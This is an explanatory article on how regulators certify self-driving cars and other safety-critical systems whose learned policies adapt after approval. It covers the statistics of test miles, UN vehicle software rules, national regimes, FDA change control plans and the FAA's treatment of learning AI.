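# Certifying self-driving cars and other safety-critical learning agents so that online adaptation stays close to an approved policy

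## Why approval is tied to one fixed policy

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driver. Before a vehicle with an ADS may carry passengers in traffic, somebody has to decide that it drives safely enough. Many countries require type approval before sale, which means an authority must decide that the vehicle type meets rules such as UN Regulation No. 185. Elsewhere, manufacturers certify their own compliance. Both approaches rely on evidence of how the system behaved in simulation, on test tracks and on public roads.

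Machine learning complicates certification because learned driving software can keep changing after the tests end. According to *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), a report from the intergovernmental International Transport Forum, code that reconfigures itself using data from its own operation can invalidate the original certification, which was for "a now different vehicle-software system".

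### A car that learns to merge

A self-driving car joining a motorway from a slip road follows a policy, a rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. The rule can assign probabilities to actions. For example, when the gap in traffic is under two seconds, the car might merge with probability 0.1 and otherwise wait. Once the manufacturer has tested the car with this rule and the regulator has accepted the results, the rule becomes the approved policy, meaning the fixed policy that the approval evidence refers to. Technical papers often call it the baseline, base or source policy.

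On the road, most drivers turn out to make room when the car takes a short gap. Because this saves time, the car's learning algorithm raises the probability of taking one from 0.1 to 0.4. Changing the policy from experience gathered in service is called online adaptation. A car with a frozen policy keeps the same parameters until the next approved software release.

The more assertive car may never leave its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the manufacturer designed it to drive. The domain limits where and when the car drives, but it doesn't limit how the car merges.

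The manufacturer's main document is the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For merging, it might claim that the car detects vehicles behind it, takes only gaps it can complete and aborts safely, with test results under each claim. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) lists the standards that shape such arguments: ISO 26262 for malfunctioning electronics, ISO 21448 for hazards that arise without a malfunction, ISO/PAS 8800 for AI components, and UL 4600 for scrutinising the evidence behind an autonomy claim. A certificate is narrower. It is a proof or statistical bound, under stated assumptions, that a policy or set of policies meets a safety property, for instance that the car collides in fewer than one merge in a million on roads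 like the test roads. When the car starts taking short gaps, the wording of the safety case doesn't change, but the results under "takes only gaps it can complete" were measured on the policy the car followed before.

### The same problem in symbols

Researchers usually write such problems as a Markov decision process, a model that Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues consider especially useful for certification in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2022). At each time step t, the world is in a state s, here the positions and speeds of the car and its neighbours and the length of ramp left. The car takes an action a, such as accelerating or holding back. The transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) give the chance of each possible next state s′, taking into account how other drivers respond. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Most of the theory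 assumes that the car observes the full state, although a real car's sensors capture only part of it.

A policy π assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action in each state. Two numbers score every step: a reward r(s, a), such as progress towards the destination, and a safety cost c(s, a), such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The horizon H is the number of steps that count, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later steps weigh against earlier ones. The expected totals under a policy are

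J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  and  C(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ],  with t running from 0 to H − 1.

A safe learner tries to make J(π) large while keeping C(π) below a limit d. If γ is 1 and the process stops at the first collision, C(π) is the probability of a collision per trip. That probability depends on both the policy and the transition probabilities, so it changes when either the car's driving or the surrounding traffic changes.

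### Four kinds of change

"Adaptation" can mean several things, with very different consequences for an approval. The mildest is estimating a quantity within fixed code. For example, a car estimates road friction from wheel slip and leaves a longer gap when the road is slippery. The car still uses the rule the manufacturer tested for turning observations into actions, so the test evidence still applies, provided the tests covered the range of friction values and the likely errors in the estimate.

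When a car learns as it drives, its policy changes. A car that uses short, crowded slip roads every day drifts towards a policy that an identical car in the countryside never develops. After a year, ten thousand cars of one approved type may each be running a different policy, supported by evidence from only that car's miles.

Fleet learning pools data from all the cars' trips and sends a continually updated policy back to them. Experience accumulates much faster, but a mistake in the policy reaches every car.

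In central retraining, engineers collect fleet data, train a new version away from the road, test it and release it. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, note that manufacturers of autonomous vehicles already train the driving software incrementally on data from test fleets and even from commercial operation. The policy stays frozen between releases, so somebody can examine each new version before vehicles use it. Online adaptation, in which one vehicle or a fleet learns while in service, removes the opportunity for that examination.

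### Why anyone wants certified behaviour

The people at risk often did not choose the technology. When the merging car takes a short gap, its passenger gains a few seconds and the driver behind has to brake. The International Transport Forum reports that in 2018 an automated vehicle on a test drive killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road. It also cites a European Commission expert group's demand that no category of road user face greater risk than before. Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a legal scholar, also list the transfer of risk from one group to another among the problems that a "safer than a human driver" test does not resolve.

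One reply is that human drivers kill people anyway, so a learner that ends up safer than they are should be free to learn. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes the counterargument that a drug company cannot skip the rules for trials just because cancer patients would die in the meantime. Schneier finds both arguments compelling. The drug comparison seems right about who carries the burden of proof, but it leaves open how much proof is enough.

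Cars running identical software also share its faults, so a bad update can endanger people around every car in a fleet at once, whereas a human driver's bad habit endangers only those around one car. The International Transport Forum, drawing on Koopman and Widen, warns that an update or a change in the driving environment may produce a cluster of crashes with a common cause. Calculations that assume failures are random and independent are unlikely to predict such a cluster.

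Responsibility for crashes is another reason to tie approval to one fixed policy. A human driver holds the licence and answers for the crash, but the occupants of an automated car do not answer for its driving, so an investigator has to establish which policy was in control and who released it. Established safety practice, as Terrosi and colleagues describe it, is to change a critical system as little as possible and document each change clearly, whereas further training leaves no record that a verifier could use directly. Salako and Muhammad suggest logging every decision of a car's safety monitor together with the software version. This is straightforward with numbered releases, but a policy that changes after every trip would need a new version number each time.

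### How many miles prove how much

The remaining reason is that the failures that matter most are too rare to observe quickly. Let F be the probability of a failure in any one mile. If miles are independent and F is constant, the chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − F)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−nF) when F is small. The 95% upper bound on F is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Setting e^(−nF) = 0.05 gives nF ≈ 2.996, so the bound after n miles without a failure is about 3/n.

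*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to American roads, where human driving then led to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. An automated car would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, from the US road safety agency NHTSA, estimates a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which raises the required distance to about 294 million miles.

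The 275 million miles is the best case, in which no one dies. By the same method, a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20%, instead of only bounding it, would require observing about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles.

Kalra and Paddock were asking what test driving could demonstrate before deployment. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to an engineers' mailing list, called the resulting 400 years of test driving silly because the figure assumes only a hundred cars. A hundred thousand cars, each driven an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. But putting that many cars on public roads would already be a deployment. Fleets have grown, and by September 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reported 271 million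 driverless miles, according to Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*.

Rates of less severe events can be bounded much sooner because those events are more common. In the 2016 report, human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without a reported injury are enough for the same kind of bound. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study over roughly 50 million miles that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for the robotaxis and 4.06 for human drivers. At those rates, the robotaxis had about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 203, a difference far too large to attribute to chance. This is good evidence about crashes in general but weaker evidence about deaths.

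### Whose miles are they?

This arithmetic assumes that F stays constant. Lorenzo Strigini, a specialist in software reliability to whom Jones was replying, pointed out that the 2016 argument assumes that neither the system nor its pattern of use changes. If the policy changes, a clean record bounds only the average failure rate of all the policies that drove those miles. Suppose that older versions drove 274 million miles without a death, and that the latest version has driven 1 million miles and causes a death every 10 million, about nine times the human rate. The combined record would still have a 90% chance of showing no deaths. A total like Waymo's builds up over years of software releases, so one cannot simply credit it to the current version.

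Even a small change in policy can greatly weaken the safety claim that the existing evidence supports. Suppose the approved merging policy has completed a million merges without a collision, 1,000 of them into gaps of under two seconds. The upper bound on its collision rate is 3 per million merges overall, but 3 per thousand for short gaps alone. If the adapted car now makes 5% of its merges into short gaps, those merges could add 0.05 × 0.003, or 150 collisions per million, even if the car handles each gap exactly as before. That is fifty times the original bound, although no collision has been observed.

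Safety engineers mostly conclude that test evidence applies only to the software version tested. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires that the tests behind a reliability claim use the same version of the software. It says reusing data from earlier versions of machine-learned components is probably infeasible because nobody can explain what changed inside them. MITRE's *Safety Building Blocks of Highly Automated Vehicles* (2021) is less strict, saying that after an update to the software or decision model, earlier real or simulated miles "may no longer indicate safety quality".

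Discarding every mile at every update is wasteful, though, and some of that evidence can be kept. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) starts from an assessor who believes, with probability φ, that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, however safe the old one was. It then calculates the lowest confidence in the new version that is consistent with the assessor's stated beliefs. As the old version's clean record grows without limit, that confidence rises towards a ceiling, which is φ before the new version has driven at all. On this reasoning, an assessor who is 95% sure that the update did no harm can be at most 95% sure that the updated car meets its target until it has driven, even if its predecessor drove a billion clean miles. If the target is the 2016 human death rate and the assessor's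 more optimistic hypothesis is a rate ten times lower, the paper's formula implies that the new version must drive roughly 170 million clean miles to raise that confidence from 95% to 99%.

The condition "however safe the old one was" matters most. The same researchers found that if an assessor believes only that new versions are usually no worse than old ones, a longer clean record for the old version first raises confidence in the new one and eventually lowers it. A very long record suggests that the old version was exceptionally safe and therefore harder to match. *On reliability assessment when a software-based system is replaced* (2019) shows that an assessor who takes the old software's reliability distribution as the starting point for the new one gets over-optimistic predictions, even when the new software is sure to be better.

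The stronger belief is most clearly justified when an independent safety monitor is added to an otherwise unchanged car, so that the new version fails only in situations where the old one also failed. More training does not guarantee this. In simulations, Terrosi and colleagues paired a learned driving controller with a fixed safety monitor and found that extra training could make the controller safer by itself but the whole vehicle less safe, because the remaining hazards were increasingly of kinds the monitor could not handle.

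The merging car's case is even weaker, because it adapted to save time and nobody has argued that short gaps are safer. Bakirtzis and colleagues would make approval revisable, as a list of permitted uses and contexts that grows or shrinks with testing throughout the system's life. Another option is to certify in advance a set of policies around the approved one, so that the car may adapt within that set without another 275 million miles of driving. This first requires a measure of how far a policy has moved from the approved one.

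## How road-vehicle rules treat changes after approval

The main international rule on changing a vehicle's software is the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 156* (2021). It was made under a 1958 treaty whose parties, including the European Union and Japan, recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The regulation requires the manufacturer to assess whether an update affects an approval the vehicle already holds, which determines whether an authority has to examine the change. It does not include a measure of how far the updated software departs from the approved version. Assessing each update this way works tolerably well for software that engineers release in numbered versions, but badly for a car that changes its own policy between trips.

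### One update, step by step

Suppose engineers retrain the merging car's software centrally so that a new version takes short gaps as often as the adapted car did. The manufacturer wants to send this version to cars already on the road.

The manufacturer first needs a software update management system, a documented set of processes for preparing, checking and delivering updates. Before seeing any particular update, an approval authority assesses these processes and issues a certificate that lasts at most three years. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a page from Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency, describes the assessment as an audit that uses interviews as well as documents.

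The software also needs an identifier, and Regulation No. 156 provides for an "RX software identification number", or RXSWIN, in which X stands for the regulation that governs the system, such as No. 79 for steering. For each number, the manufacturer keeps a register of the software versions it covers, along with data such as checksums that would reveal an alteration. Many versions can share one number. India's AIS 190 standard closely follows the UN regulation, and the *Interpretation manual for AIS 190* (2024), from the Indian test agency ICAT, explains that the number should change only when an update leads to an extension or renewal of the approval. Two cars with the same RXSWIN may therefore merge into traffic differently, so a crash investigator would also need to know the software version.

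Next, the manufacturer must check whether the update alters any parameter that defines an approved system or that the authority relied on in approving it. It must also check whether the update adds or alters functions, and consider whether "test results no longer cover the vehicle after modification". Finally, it must look for effects on other systems, such as the mismatch that Terrosi and colleagues found between a retrained controller and its safety monitor. ICAT accepts that a manufacturer's process can catch only a limited number of these interactions.

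The merging car passes some of these checks easily. It could already merge before the update, so it has gained no new function. It is much harder to tell whether the old test results still cover it. An engineer could argue that they do, because the approval tests included 1,000 merges into short gaps, all without a collision. A sceptic could reply that this is far too little evidence for a car that will now take such gaps routinely. The regulation sets no number of tests that would settle the question.

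When manufacturers check an update for new functions, the rules have them compare the updated vehicle with the vehicle as the authority approved it, not with the previous release. This offers some protection against drift, in which a manufacturer raises the probability of merging into a short gap from 0.10 to 0.12, then to 0.14, and defends each step as tiny. But the check can miss such changes, because a car that merges more boldly still has the same list of functions.

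If the manufacturer concludes that an update does not affect any approval, it may release it without contacting the authority, as long as it documents the change and delivers it safely. ICAT gives bug fixes as an example. If the update may affect an approval, the manufacturer must apply for a new approval or an extension of the existing one to cover the changed version, and wait for the decision. The manufacturer therefore makes the first judgement about whether an update needs outside review. Authorities periodically audit a sample of the records, so a wrongly judged update can reach the road before anyone outside the company sees it.

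When delivering an update, the manufacturer must also record its purpose, the functions it may affect and the vehicles that will receive it, and confirm that the software has passed verification and validation. If an installation fails, the car must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. Users must be able to find out what an update will change before it is installed.

### When nobody releases a version

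Fleet learning fits this scheme in principle, because every new policy sent to the cars is an update. But a fleet that updated its policy every night would need 365 assessments a year, each confirming that the new policy had passed its tests. The manufacturer could automate much of the record-keeping, but a day's evidence about rare collisions could not replace millions of test miles.

It is less clear how the rules apply to a single car that learns as it drives. The United Nations regulation defines a software update as a package that upgrades software to a new version. This car receives no package, so its learning is arguably not an update. But the regulation's definition of software includes digital data as well as instructions, and so covers learned parameters. The manufacturer must also be able to verify that the software in a car matches the versions in the register. If the checksum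 covers the learned parameters, the check fails as soon as the car adjusts one of them. If 10,000 cars each adjusted their policy after each of four daily trips, they would produce 40,000 unregistered versions a day.

A manufacturer might try to store the learned parameters separately and leave them out of the checksum, as it could with an estimate of road friction. The regulation's definitions don't distinguish the two, since both are digital data. But they differ in their test evidence, because the approval tests could not have covered a merging policy that the car had yet to learn. An authority that took the question about test coverage seriously would have good reason to reject the workaround. Regulation No. 156 therefore doesn't ban online adaptation, but it makes adaptation impractical for any policy that matters to an approval.

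Current revisions of the regulation still rely on numbered versions. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, a page on a website that tracks UN vehicle rules, describes a paper on how to interpret the amended regulation. Under that interpretation, every approval that a manufacturer assesses during an update needs its own identification number, unless the manufacturer plans no updates to the system concerned. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026) describes a plan to let manufacturers apply for new approvals that separate the software of vehicles already registered from the software of new ones. This would help when the hardware changes during production, but not when ten thousand cars have identical hardware and different policies.

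### The new UN rules for automated driving

Regulation No. 156 covers software updates in general. In June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted two sets of rules for systems that do all the driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval under the 1958 treaty. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement that includes countries without type approval, such as the United States. The global regulation has no direct effect on manufacturers, but countries that vote for it agree to put it through their own rule-making process.

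Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force and can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that it would probably take effect in about a month. However, the legally relevant document is a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, which still describes the regulation as a draft and gives the treaty's parties six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them object, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force the same day. It will not bind a country that has objected or has given notice that it will not apply the regulation from that date.

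Both sets of rules rely more on the manufacturer's processes and arguments than on fixed driving tests with pass marks, as the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained in a session recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The manufacturer needs a safety management system, the processes by which it finds and controls risks throughout the life of the ADS, and auditors examine this system. It also needs a safety case, which under the global regulation must show that the ADS can safely perform the entire driving task, with evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing, contrasts this approach with setting a single clear-cut measure of performance. UN News reports that the ADS must drive at least as well as a competent human.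 After approval, the manufacturer must keep monitoring its vehicles' performance and report the results.

Under rules of this kind, an authority that already audits how a company manages risk could in theory also audit how its cars learn, and approve the learning procedure instead of each resulting policy. The safety case is an obstacle because it must support a claim about how the ADS drives, and its test results come from a particular policy. Cars, buses and lorries also fall within the scope of both No. 185 and No. 156, so a manufacturer that retrains an approved ADS must consider test coverage, as it would for any other update.

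In-service monitoring is too slow to fill the gap. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 200 miles a day covers 6 million miles in a month. At the American rate for human drivers, 77 injuries per 100 million miles, it can expect 4.6 injuries in that time. If a change in policy doubles the rate, it can expect 9.2. But an unchanged fleet would have nine or more injuries by chance in about one month in twenty. A month of reports would therefore suggest a problem but not confirm it, and by then a fleet that learned every night would have driven under thirty different policies. Monitoring is much more useful when the policy stays the same long enough for reports to accumulate.

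The rules will keep changing. The guidance on how to interpret them is still a draft, which WP.29 may adopt in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs also reports that a second phase of work is expected to include at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029. The candidate amendments it lists for this phase include the European Commission's October 2026 proposal that manufacturers should have an emergency recovery plan for failures across a whole fleet. Such a recovery is simplest when every car can return to the same known policy.

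### The UN debate on learning in service

The rules don't ban online adaptation by name, although UN experts have discussed a ban in GRVA, the working party on automated vehicles that prepares proposals for WP.29. GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial intelligence definition and specifics of its application for automated road vehicles* (2021) records the exchange, which took place in February 2021. Russia's expert suggested treating AI as ordinary software that needs no design requirements of its own. The expert from CLEPA, the European association of automotive suppliers, replied that regulators did have problems to address, including continuous learning in individual vehicles as opposed to whole fleets. The discussion ended there for lack of time.

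At a session in September 2022, the expert from OICA, the vehicle manufacturers' international organisation, supported the view that any new version of AI software relevant to an approval needs approval under Regulation No. 156 before deployment. At the same session, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the expert from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, called for developers to freeze and test AI software before deploying it. The American expert questioned the need to regulate AI.

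In May 2023, the ITU expert advised GRVA to consider a general ban on online learning in automotive products. The session record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023) shows milder positions from other experts. France's expert welcomed the principle that software should be "validated and then frozen", and noted that machine learning raises problems of change over time and inconsistent results in repeated tests. Japan's expert was concerned about how the technology would behave after deployment. The European Commission's expert saw a benefit in monitoring vehicles in service. Canada's expert preferred technology-neutral requirements, which would hold a learning car to the same standard as any other.

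A general ban on "online learning features" would be easy to enforce and would prevent each car in a fleet from developing its own policy. But it could be too broad, catching a car that merely refines its estimate of tyre grip. France's principle is more precise about what the authority needs, which is a policy that stays as it was during validation. It leaves open how often manufacturers may replace that policy with a newly validated one.

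WP.29 adopted softer wording in June 2024. GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) summarises its recommendation that updates to AI software should not "significantly modify certified functions" unless certification resumes. The word "significantly" implies that some modifications are small enough to go ahead, so somebody has to decide what counts as small. This is straightforward for a braking distance, but for a policy that assigns probabilities to actions in millions of possible situations, it requires the kind of measure that Regulation No. 156 lacks.

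A UN working group on AI has since been preparing a reference document on AI in vehicle safety systems. An April 2026 draft noted that regulators might need to evaluate whether current provisions adequately cover testing and updating AI, according to the document list on GlobalAutoRegs. The group submitted a version to WP.29 in June. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence* describes this version as a draft that sets out risks and illustrative ways of managing them. The American carmakers' association AAPC wanted neutral, factual language that would not pre-empt future regulation, according to comments summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a proposal, made by July, to reorganise the text.

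The most explicit statement on online learning comes from a late-2026 text that seems to belong to this drafting work. According to the summary on GlobalAutoRegs, regulated automotive safety systems do not learn through incremental training in the field, and retraining produces a new version that the manufacturer must validate, verify and assess again before releasing it under Regulation No. 156. The text describes industry practice, has no legal force and could still change. Under the group's drafting instructions, also on GlobalAutoRegs, contributors are to avoid prescriptive guidance. The statement is therefore good evidence that manufacturers and regulators regard freezing trained systems as normal, but it does not prohibit learning in the field.

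The same group has listed "concept drift" among the risks of AI in service. Concept drift occurs when the right response to what a system observes changes after training, for example because other drivers start to behave differently around automated cars. Freezing a policy does not protect against this. The manufacturer has to notice the drift and release a new version, and until then the car follows a policy that suits the traffic less and less.

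### Europe, China, Britain and the United States

National and regional rules add their own conditions. The EU has had a type-approval scheme for fully automated vehicles since 2022, well before the UN's. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers vehicles operating in a predefined area or on fixed routes between hubs, and automated valet parking. The regulation has its own software identification number, modelled on the RXSWIN. As originally adopted, it lists "gap acceptance" among the tactical functions of driving, so the authority's approval clearly covers the merging car's choice of gap.

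The EU regulation also defines a vehicle type as vehicles that do not differ in essential aspects, including the characteristics and design of the ADS. Cars that have each learned a different policy might no longer belong to one type, in which case one type approval could not cover them all. This is an inference from the definition, but a manufacturer would find it hard to argue that an ADS's driving policy is inessential. EU whole-vehicle approval now also requires compliance with Regulation No. 156. Online adaptation is therefore impractical in the EU, although the EU regulation's definitions and articles do not mention it.

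In March 2026 the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the scheme. It made it possible for manufacturers to register unlimited numbers of vehicles with automated valet parking, where they had previously been limited to 1,500 per type a year. It also requires the operating manual for such a system to include a process for assessing planned changes to the operational design domain. This process slightly resembles the predetermined change plans that medical regulators accept, but it covers changes to where the car operates, such as a new layout in a car park, and not changes to the car's policy within the same car park.

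China published its mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. It applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The standard covers both systems that may ask a person to take over and systems that don't need a person as a fallback, and it sets detailed rules for how a vehicle must bring itself to a safe stop. According to the session record on GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative at GRVA said the national rules are based on the draft global regulation, with additional and more detailed provisions.

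Since 2021, China's industry ministry has forbidden manufacturers to add or update automated driving functions over the air without its approval. A separate national standard, GB 44496, has requirements for managing software updates similar to those in Regulation No. 156. A manufacturer that sent its fleet a newly learned driving policy every night would need the ministry's approval each time, which in effect bans continual fleet learning. The rule doesn't explicitly cover cars that learn entirely on board, but it would be strange for a regulator to let a car change its own driving policy without approval when the manufacturer can't.

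Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates an authorisation for self-driving vehicles in addition to ordinary type approval. Each authorised vehicle must have a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", that is responsible for how it drives. The government must set safety principles that aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and it can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. Much of the detail is left to secondary legislation, and in 2025 the government planned to implement the full scheme in the second half of 2027. The Act does not ban online adaptation, but whether it is permitted in practice will depend on the conditions attached to each authorisation. The responsible company also has reason to want to know which policy is in control, since it must answer for the car's driving.

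The United States comes closest to permitting online adaptation. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and they need no federal approval before changing the driving software. Those standards have traditionally dealt more with equipment such as brakes, lamps and airbags than with driving behavior. State permits can impose further conditions on driverless services. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the American representative at GRVA praised the new global regulation and announced plans to publish the draft for public comment. The regulation will change American law only if the government adopts it through its own process.

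Federal regulators check changes after release, through recalls. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA and fix it free of charge, and the agency can also investigate and order a recall itself. For an automated car the fix is often another software update, as when Waymo recalled its robotaxis over their behaviour around school buses. This system lets companies improve their cars quickly, but it also means that some bad changes are discovered on public roads.

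Recalls also depend on identifying which vehicles have the defect. With numbered releases, those are the cars running a certain version. If each of ten thousand cars has learned its own way of merging, the manufacturer must examine every car's policy to find the cars that merge into dangerous gaps, or recall all of them. The obvious remedy would be to return every car to the last tested policy, provided the manufacturer has kept a copy and can still install it.

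## Approving a range of changes in advance: medical devices and aviation

Under UN Regulation No. 156, a manufacturer assesses how a software change affects its approval after engineers have made the change. American medical-device law lets a manufacturer seek approval beforehand by submitting a predetermined change plan with a new device. The plan describes which changes the manufacturer may make later and how it will check each one. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. This is the closest existing legal instrument to an approved limit on how far a learning system may change.

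The FDA accepted such plans before Congress gave it explicit authority in December 2022. An early plan covered changes to Caption Guidance, software that the agency authorised in February 2020 to help medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. Yesil Science's *FDA Approves Self-Updating Cancer Planning AI* (2026) reports a recent clearance for cancer-planning software, apparently GE HealthCare's MIM Contour. A change plan can also cover retraining by engineers, so "self-updating" does not necessarily mean that the software learns by itself.

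### What a change plan contains

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives detailed, nonbinding advice on plans for AI devices. The current edition, from August 2025, keeps the same three parts for a plan: a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for making and testing them, and an impact assessment.

In the description, the manufacturer lists a small number of specific changes that it can test. Retraining a model on more data of the same kind usually qualifies, as does adding support for a new camera that meets stated specifications, but changing the device's intended use does not. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to make changes, whether people or software will implement them, and whether every device will receive them.

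The protocol covers data, retraining, performance tests and the delivery of updates. Engineers must keep the test data separate from the training data and set the pass marks beforehand. If a modified version fails because of the modification, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the version.

The FDA illustrates this with a hypothetical monitor that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. The plan allows this if sensitivity, the share of real episodes that the monitor detects, stays within a stated margin of the original device's. The FDA wants each retrained version tested against both the latest version and the original. If the original detects 90% of episodes and the margin is two percentage points, the comparison with the original would prevent a series of small losses from lowering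 sensitivity below 88%.

With these figures, a standard statistical test needs about 3,500 recorded episodes per version to have an 80% chance of confirming that an equally sensitive update is within the margin. A group of hospitals could collect that many. They could also reuse the recordings, because the patient's signals stay the same whichever version analyses them. Recordings of traffic are much less useful for testing a merging policy. If the car waited, the recording doesn't show how the driver behind would have reacted had it pulled out.

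The impact assessment compares the benefits and risks of each change separately, then examines how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. It also covers effects on the rest of the device, which for a car would include its safety monitor.

The permission is narrow. In another version of the monitor example, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, without losing sensitivity or raising more false alarms. The manufacturer would need a new authorisation to advertise this ability, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. A manufacturer that departs from its plan may be selling what American law calls an "adulterated" device, which the government can seize. Changing the plan itself also generally requires a new application.

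### Changes that software makes by itself

The FDA's advice explicitly covers "continuous learning", in which software modifies the model without a person reviewing each change. The agency says it will consider plans that include it, and suggests that manufacturers set "boundaries or guardrails" for automatic updates. It does not specify what form those boundaries should take, and advises manufacturers to discuss them with its reviewers before applying.

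A plan may also let devices at different sites differ if the manufacturer explains which local conditions justify the differences. The FDA's example is software that recommends ventilator settings. The manufacturer retrains it for patients with a particular condition, checks the new version against patient outcomes and adverse events, and installs it only at the relevant sites. Each local version has passed its tests before anyone relies on it. Ten thousand cars that each adjust their own merging policy could not follow this procedure unless the tests ran automatically or covered the whole range of permitted policies beforehand.

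Rollback, the return of a device to an earlier version, gets less attention. The FDA's list of questions for manufacturers to consider includes whether there will be criteria or a plan for it, "if applicable". A regulator would presumably want a firmer commitment for a car that can change its behaviour overnight.

A research letter by Dabek and colleagues covering 2023 to 2025 found that most manufacturers of AI-enabled devices were not using change plans (described in RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). Dabek and colleagues call this a "missed opportunity". One plausible reason is that a manufacturer must commit to specific changes and pass marks before it has seen the data that would prompt those changes.

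Regulators are nevertheless extending the idea. *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that an international forum of device regulators finalised principles for change plans in August. The FDA's draft guidance *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024) is not limited to AI, and the agency included a final version in its list of proposed guidances for fiscal 2026.

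### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains a similar rule. The provider of a high-risk AI system must normally repeat its conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". For a system that continues to learn in service, a change does not count as substantial if the provider had determined it by the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation, along with the technical means of keeping the system compliant. The Act does not specify a testing protocol in nearly as much detail as the FDA does.

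As adopted, the Act applies its high-risk rules to AI in regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this until August 2028 at the latest.

A car manufacturer gets little from the rule in any case, because vehicle type-approval law is on a list of product laws to which most of the Act does not apply directly. When the Commission writes new rules for AI safety components under those laws, it must take into account the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. The provision on changes determined in advance is in a different part of the Act, so the Commission does not have to carry it over. Unless it does, the manufacturer of the merging car cannot rely on that provision to defend an adapted policy.

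Aviation law is on the same list, and EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has started to turn the Act's requirements into rules for the sector. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the specifications cover AI that assists people and AI that collaborates with them. Neither category describes a system that performs the whole task alone, as an ADS does. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, applying the framework to particular branches of aviation. Its earlier guidance dealt with models that developers freeze before approval.

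### Learned and learning systems in aviation

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes frozen from adapting software more sharply than most regulators do. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, released in August 2024, uses "learned AI" for a system that developers train beforehand and that stays fixed in operation, and "learning AI" for one that keeps changing in service.

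For learned AI, which does not change during operation, the FAA expects to rely largely on its existing regulations, supplemented by new methods of showing compliance. Manufacturers may retrain a system on data from service, but each new version must go through safety assurance again, which limits how often they can update it. For learning AI, which keeps changing during operation, the FAA accepts that nobody can qualify every version, so the assurance strategy "will need to address the learning itself". It suggests this may take new regulations requiring, for example, active performance monitoring or recurrent certification.

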